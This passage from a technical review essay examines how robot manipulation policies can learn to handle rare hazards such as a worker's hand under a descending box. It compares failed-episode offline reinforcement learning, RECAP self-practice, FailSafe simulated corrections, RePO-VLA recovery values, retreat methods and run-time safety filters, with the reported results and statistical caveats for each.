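Large datasets also contain many unplanned recoveries. At the rate Hu and colleagues found in DROID, an hour of recordings contains about eight episodes with a recovery, so 100,000 hours would contain about 800,000. These would still be a small share of the data, and most would follow harmless mistakes, but a large network could learn a lot from that many examples. By comparison, Xiao and colleagues improved π0's success with only 50 corrective recordings for each type of error.

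Adding operators with different habits can cover states that more hours from the same operators would miss. One person may approach a box from the left, another from above, and a third may overshoot and steer back. This variety lowers the ratio $C$ and supplies some of the spread-out data that plain cloning needs. Adding operators will not help much if they all follow the same strict protocol.

There is some evidence that pretraining on large datasets helps. On the SO-101 arm, π0.5 and Wall-X, which had such pretraining, recovered more often than ACT, which did not. But SmolVLA was also pretrained and did no better than ACT. The policies differed in other ways too, so the effect of data cannot be isolated from this comparison. Hu and colleagues note that some VLAs recover in published results, but that it is unclear whether they do so systematically.

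The best version of the proposal would record operators during ordinary work, with other people around. Suppose, as before, that the worker reaches under a descending box once in 2,000 moves and that a move takes 33 seconds. Then 100,000 hours of recordings would contain about 5,400 such events, and in each one the operator presumably stopped or steered away. A hundred arms working eight hours a day would collect these recordings in 125 working days. Nobody would have to stage the events, and the people nearby would face only the ordinary risk of working beside an operator-controlled arm.

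These events would make up about one move in 2,000, so training that weights every move equally might still neglect them. Engineers could give these events more weight, as Spencer and colleagues propose for rare states, but would first have to find them among nearly 11 million moves. Operators might also sometimes stop too late, and a policy would copy those late stops along with the timely ones.

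Developers would also have to change what they record. If the protocol keeps everyone except the operator out of the workspace, even 100,000 hours of demonstrations will include no examples of a hand under a box.

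## What other sources can supply the missing experience?

Engineers who want a policy to cope with a hand under a box need experience from sources other than clean demonstrations. The policy may lack information about what such a state looks like, which action is right in it, and how much harm a wrong action can do. Most other sources supply only one or two of these.

### Failed episodes

A recording of a collision shows what a dangerous state looks like and what a wrong action leads to, but not what the robot should have done. Wang and colleagues looked for a way to train mobile robots on collisions without teaching the robots to copy them.

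Their robot drives to a goal in an unknown room, using a laser scanner that measures the distance to nearby surfaces. The demonstrations came from an existing policy, trained by reinforcement learning, that drove a simulated robot around a cluttered room. Episodes that reached the goal went into one dataset, and episodes that ended in a collision went into another. The two datasets held 200,000 samples in total, 90% of them from successful episodes.

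Wang and colleagues then applied offline reinforcement learning, with a reward for reaching the goal, a penalty for colliding and a small reward for getting closer:

1. A value network learns from both datasets how much reward to expect from each state and from each action in it.
2. For every recorded action, the network estimates the advantage $A$, which is how much better that action is than what the robot could normally expect in that state.
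3. The policy copies actions from the successful episodes only, and copies those with a high advantage more strongly:

$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\,\sim\,\text{successes}}\Big[e^{\,A(s,a)}\,\log \pi(a\mid s)\Big]$$

Suppose two successful episodes pass the same cabinet, one close to it and one farther away, and several failed episodes hit it. The collisions lower the estimated value of passing close, so that path might have an advantage of −1, compared with +1 for the wider path. The policy then gives the wider path about seven times as much weight. The collisions change how much weight the policy gives each successful action, but they cannot add an action that no successful episode contains.

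Wang and colleagues compared this with three other training methods, in the room the data came from and in two new rooms. The figures after ± are standard deviations across trials.

| Training | Collisions, all rooms | Collisions, hardest room | Reached the goal, all rooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloning the successes | 13.11% ± 3.66 | 30.67% | 82.22% |
| Offline reinforcement learning on successes | 12.33% ± 2.71 | 27.40% | 83.27% |
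| The same, with collisions mixed in | 14.80% ± 3.01 | 32.40% | 80.80% |
| Collisions used only for the value network | 10.89% ± 1.57 | 25.33% | 85.33% |

The last method had the fewest collisions in every room, but the gain over cloning is smaller than the spread of the cloning results. The paper describes three trials of 50 tasks in each room, or 450 episodes per method. On that basis, collisions fell from 59 to 49. If the two methods were equally good, a gap at least this large would still appear in about 30% of such experiments, assuming independent episodes. Detecting a true difference of this size reliably would take about 3,400 episodes per method. (The percentages in the two middle rows don't match whole numbers of episodes out of 150 per room, so those methods may have had a different number of trials.)

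The room affected the collision rate much more than the use of failures did. The cloned policy collided in 5.33% of episodes in the room it had trained on and 30.67% in the hardest new one. Using the collisions lowered the rate in the hardest room by about five percentage points.

Collisions made up a tenth of the dataset, but Wang and colleagues limited them to 1.5% of each batch used to train the value network, because more might have made the robot too cautious.

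They also ran the policy on a wheeled robot and a four-legged one. The policy reached its goals without collisions, while the other methods hit things or got stuck, and in one test it avoided a pedestrian who appeared suddenly. They give no trial counts for these tests. The pedestrian result is plausible for a robot with a laser scanner, since a person's legs produce distance readings much like those of other obstacles. A robot arm that works from camera images does not have this advantage.

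### The robot's own experience

Wang and colleagues never let their robot practise with the new policy. Physical Intelligence did, for the successor to π0.5 that learned from its own attempts. Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025), in *π\*0.6*, call the training method RECAP. It has four steps:

1. Pretrain a value network and a VLA on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, then fine-tune the VLA on demonstrations of the task.
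2. Run the robot on the task. A person marks each episode as a success or a failure, and in some episodes an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
3. Retrain the value network on all the data for the task. It learns to predict how many steps remain until success, and gives failed episodes a very low value.
4. Retrain the VLA on all the data, with a text label on each stretch of actions that marks its advantage as positive or negative. When the robot works, the engineers always supply the positive label.

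Step 4 lets the policy train on poor actions without reproducing them, because the policy learns to associate them with the negative label. Each retraining starts again from the pretrained models, which Amin and colleagues found helped avoid drift over several rounds. This may help with the kind of instability Xu and colleagues saw when they repeatedly retrained a small network.

To compute the advantage, RECAP looks 50 steps ahead, which is one second at the robot's control rate. Every step costs 1. Suppose the value network expects the box-moving arm to need 300 more steps:

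| What happens in the next 50 steps | Expected steps left afterwards | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| The arm makes normal progress | 250 | 0 |
| The arm finds a quicker grasp | 220 | +30 |
| The box slips and the arm has to start again | 400 | −150 |
| The arm stops for a hand on the shelf | 300 | −50 |

The engineers set the threshold for a positive label so that about 40% of the robot's own data usually passes. Stopping for a hand would therefore probably get a negative label, although it is the right action. It would score better if earlier recordings had trained the value network to predict a delay whenever a hand is in view. If an expert takes over and stops the arm, RECAP always labels the action positive. So for this hazard, the useful training data would have to come from the expert.

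After training on the robot's own data, the policy did well on ordinary tasks. It succeeded in more than 90% of attempts at folding T-shirts and shorts, assembling boxes and making espresso, though its success rate was lower on more varied laundry. On the varied laundry and the espresso, it completed more than twice as many tasks per hour as a version fine-tuned on demonstrations alone, and failed about half as often. One robot made espresso for 13 hours. In another experiment, the team started every episode with a T-shirt laid out so that the earlier policy often folded it wrongly. Two rounds of 600 attempts raised the success rate to 97%.

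These gains came from the robot's unaided attempts as well as from expert corrections. In a later version of the paper, Amin and colleagues removed the unaided attempts from the training data, and the policy got worse at folding T-shirts and shorts. They explain that corrections help to fix large mistakes but interrupt the task and vary in quality.

Amin and colleagues measured success and speed, not safety. Some accidents count as failures, such as dropping the espresso machine's filter holder or spilling the coffee. The value network also detected mistakes in an episode in which a robot tipped over a water filter. But if an arm bruised someone and still finished the box in time, the attempt would count as a success. Engineers could add a penalty for contact with people, but a sensor or a person would have to report each contact.

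Like DAgger, RECAP works well for a policy's own errors but does not make outside events more common. The box-assembly experiment had two rounds of 960 attempts each. If a worker reached under the load once in 2,000 attempts, as in the earlier example, those 1,920 attempts would include about one such event.

*Failing Forward* (Zheng, Marri and colleagues, 2026) uses a policy's failures more directly. It collects failed attempts from a pretrained VLA and trains a second action generator to imitate them. Both generators share the part of the network that processes images and language. As the robot builds each action from random noise, the method pushes the result towards the successful generator's output and away from the failing one's. This steers the policy away from failures without specifying what it should do instead. Moving away from lowering the box could mean stopping or swinging the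 box sideways into the worker. The paper also uses a motion planner, a program that computes a path to a goal, to turn failed attempts into corrected ones that the policy can copy.

### Failures made in a simulator

A planner in a simulator can produce corrections in large numbers, because it has the exact position of every object. Lin, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *FailSafe*, built a system that does this without human operators:

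1. The planner completes a task in simulation, such as stacking a cube, by moving the arm through a series of poses.
2. The system changes one pose, by shifting or rotating the gripper, or freezes the arm for a while. If the task then fails, it keeps the run.
3. It picks a point on the failed path and a point on the correct path, and computes the movement between them.
4. It replays the task with this movement included. Only corrections that lead to success enter the dataset.

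The check in step 4 matters because an obvious correction, such as undoing the original shift, could drive the gripper into the object.

For three tasks, the system produced about 131,000 failures with corrections and 56,000 examples without a failure. Lin and colleagues used them to train a vision-language model that works alongside a VLA. Every ten steps, it checks for a coming failure and, if it finds one, moves the arm itself. They ran each VLA 75 times with this helper and 75 times without it, all in simulation:

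| VLA | Successes alone | Successes with the helper |
|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 59 of 75 | 62 of 75 |
| OpenVLA | 11 of 75 | 28 of 75 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 68 of 75 | 74 of 75 |

Only OpenVLA's improvement is clearly too large to be chance, and OpenVLA was by far the weakest policy. The helper also raised OpenVLA-OFT's successes from 40 to 53 of 75 on tasks with a sphere or a charger. Neither object was in the helper's training data, so the helper had learned something more general than how to correct a cube grasp.

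The helper correctly judged whether a failure was under way in 91% of 1,712 test examples, against 70% for GPT-4o. But about 76% of the examples were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored higher than GPT-4o. The helper also identified the type of failure correctly 84% of the time, against 20% for GPT-4o. Newer models may do better than GPT-4o.

FailSafe supplies all three kinds of knowledge for the errors it creates, but it defines harm as failing the task, so a correction that knocked over a glass would pass step 4 if the cube ended up in the right place. The errors are also all in the arm's own movement. Lin and colleagues say the system cannot yet correct errors involving the state of an object, which would probably include a box on its side.

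### Separating the mistake from the correction

Recordings of recoveries also contain the mistakes that came before them. If an operator drops a towel and picks it up again, a policy that copies the whole episode learns to drop the towel first. FailSafe avoids this problem by computing each correction separately.

In *RePO-VLA*, Liufu, Guo and colleagues (2026) handle this in two stages. They first cut each recovery at the point where the correction begins and train π0.5 on the correction as a separate episode. They then train on the complete recordings with a value attached to each moment. Successful and corrective actions get 1, and the actions that led to the error get 0. In an episode that failed outright, the value starts at an estimate of how closely the episode resembles successful ones and falls as the episode goes on, reaching an eighth of the estimate halfway through. This keeps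 the useful early part of a failure, such as a good approach to the object. At run time, the policy always receives a value of 1.

Towel-folding tests with two physical robot arms show how much the treatment of the data matters. In the disturbed condition, a person interfered once per attempt, for example by moving the object or forcing it to slip. Each percentage appears to come from ten attempts.

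| Training data | Success, undisturbed | Success, disturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean demonstrations only | 40% | 20% |
| Whole recovery recordings added | 0% | not tested |
| Only the corrections added, as separate episodes | 40% | 20% |
| Largest dataset, without values | 20% | 20% |
| Largest dataset, with values | 70% | 70% |

The last two rows use the same data, so the values account for the difference between 4 and 14 successes in 20 attempts. In the navigation study, too, mixing in failures without distinguishing them made the robot worse.

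Liufu and colleagues then varied the number of recovery recordings for towel folding and water pouring. Every policy also had 200 clean demonstrations per task.

| Recovery recordings per task | Successes, undisturbed | Successes, disturbed | 95% interval, disturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain π0.5) | 7 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 8% to 42% |
| 50 | 8 of 20 | 6 of 20 | 15% to 52% |
| 100 | 14 of 20 | 13 of 20 | 43% to 82% |
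| 200 | 16 of 20 | 15 of 20 | 53% to 89% |

More recovery data clearly helped, but two tasks are too few to establish how success depends on the amount of data. With 50 recordings, the complete method did no better than the first stage alone, which succeeded in 8 of 20 disturbed attempts. Liufu and colleagues suggest that so few recordings cover the failure and recovery states too sparsely for the values to help. They did not try adding the same number of clean demonstrations instead, but the comparison by Xiao and colleagues suggests that these would have helped less.

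Another experiment compared RePO-VLA with a reproduction of RECAP's offline part, using 100 recovery recordings for each. Under disturbance, RePO-VLA succeeded in 13 of 20 attempts and RECAP in 12, too small a difference to separate the two methods. Attaching some measure of quality to each action seems to matter more than the choice of measure.

The disturbances are closer to outside events than anything in FailSafe, because a person caused them. But the policy learned to continue the task afterwards, which can be the wrong response, since someone may push an arm aside to protect their fingers. Liufu and colleagues say their method learns to recover from the kinds of failure in its training data, and do not claim that it handles new ones.

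### Simulated people

Neither FailSafe nor RePO-VLA's simulator includes people, but an engineer could adapt the same method to the worker's hand. The simulator would place a hand under the descending box at a random moment, and the planner would compute a stop or a retreat. A replay would then check that the task succeeded and that the box stayed at least a set distance from the hand. This would supply the right action and a measure of harm, and cover the closest approaches, which nobody can record with real people.

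Simulation is useful mainly because it can let the box touch the hand and record what happens. Speed is a weaker reason. RePO-VLA's simulated data includes 6,392 recoveries, but at 33 seconds a move, a helper with a padded dummy hand could stage as many in about 59 hours.

Whether a policy trained this way would work around real people depends on how well the simulation matches them in several respects:

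- **Appearance:** A simulated hand may lack gloves, dirt, motion blur or the shadow of the box. The laser readings in the navigation study probably carried over to real robots more easily than camera images would.
- **Movement:** A real worker reacts to the robot. If the simulated hand always pulls back in time, the policy may learn that it is fine to keep lowering the box. If the hand never moves, the policy may learn to wait for longer than it needs to.
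- **Contact:** The simulator needs a model of how skin and bone respond to force in order to score an injury. A minimum distance is much easier to check, and is probably enough for training a policy to stop.

A simulated dataset also has to include hazards about as often as they really occur, or training has to correct for the difference. If half of the simulated moves include a hand, the policy may stop for things that only resemble hands. If it stops wrongly in 1% of moves, then at 200 moves a day it makes two false stops a day, while a real hand appears only once every ten working days. The people running the conveyor might be tempted to switch the stopping behaviour off.

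Even with the right responses in the data, the policy may not learn them reliably, as Codevilla and colleagues found in simulated driving.

### Going back to an earlier state

Some methods avoid the need for hazard data by returning the robot to states that the policy already handles. Landeg and Tambe, who warn that recovery data is expensive, have the robot return to an earlier state and try again. SafeLoop similarly moves the arm back to a saved position.

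Going back returns the robot to a familiar state, so the policy needs no new skill, only a signal that something is wrong. It also works for some outside events. If a hand stays on the shelf for three seconds and the arm takes four seconds to retreat and return, the hand will be gone when the box comes down again. But if the worker is holding a label in place for ten seconds, the arm will return to the same hand, and the policy will be no better able to handle it.

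The retreat can itself be dangerous. The path back was clear when the arm first took it, but someone may have stepped into it since. Retreating also cannot undo damage to a box, as Lou and colleagues acknowledge.

### What a safety filter does to the policy

A run-time filter supplies a rule about harm that the policy never learned. The filters that Wilkinson and colleagues and Agarwal tested greatly reduced collisions, but each time a filter changes a command, it moves the arm somewhere the policy's command would not have.

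If the policy lowers the box straight towards a hand, the filter slows the box until it hovers above the hand. No operator ever held a box there, so the next image is unfamiliar to the policy. If the policy keeps commanding the arm to descend, the box stays there until the worker withdraws the hand and then the move continues, which is a good outcome. But if the obstacle were a misplaced box on the shelf, the arm would hover until somebody noticed.

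If the obstacle lies to one side, the filter lets the arm slide past it. Suppose this leaves the gripper eight centimetres off its usual path. In the earlier drift model, the outcome 20 steps later depends on how the policy reacts to being off course:

| Policy's reaction | Factor $g$ | Offset after 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Removes a tenth of the offset at each step | 0.9 | about 1 cm |
| Ignores the offset | 1 | about 8 cm |
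| Makes the offset slightly larger | 1.05 | more than 20 cm |

The filter pushes the arm eight centimetres off course at once, whereas the policy would have drifted that far only after many small errors. With the same filter, a policy that has learned to steer back will recover, while one that hasn't will drift further and may need the filter again. Action chunks make this worse, because the policy planned the rest of its chunk from the arm's position before the push. Such pushes partly explain why Wilkinson and colleagues' filter lowered the success rate on one group of tasks.

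So a policy with a filter still needs varied data, specifically demonstrations that start from where the filter leaves the arm. Operators can record these with the filter running and obstacles placed in their way. The filter then acts like the random pushes in Zhang and colleagues' method, except that its pushes are larger and always point away from obstacles.

If the engineer saves the operator's original commands from these recordings, the policy may learn to aim at obstacles and rely on the filter to deflect the arm. Saving the motion that the arm actually made would let the policy learn to steer around obstacles itself. The filter would then intervene less often, and a faulty depth reading would be less likely to cause a collision.

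### How the sources compare

| Source | What the state looks like | The right action | The harm a wrong action can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failed episodes (Wang and colleagues) | Yes, for the failures on record | No, only a preference among successful actions | Collisions, through a penalty |
| The robot's own experience (RECAP) | Yes, for states the robot reaches | From its better attempts and from experts | Only failure and lost time |
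| Simulated failures (FailSafe) | As the simulator draws it | Yes, from a planner | Only failure of the task |
| Recoveries with values (RePO-VLA) | Yes, for failures that engineers stage or collect | Yes, from operators and a planner | Only lost progress |
| Simulated people | Approximately | Yes, if the engineer specifies it | Yes, as a distance or a force |
| Returning to an earlier state | No | One general response, to retreat | No |
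| Run-time filter | No, it measures distances instead | No, it limits commands | As a fixed distance rule |
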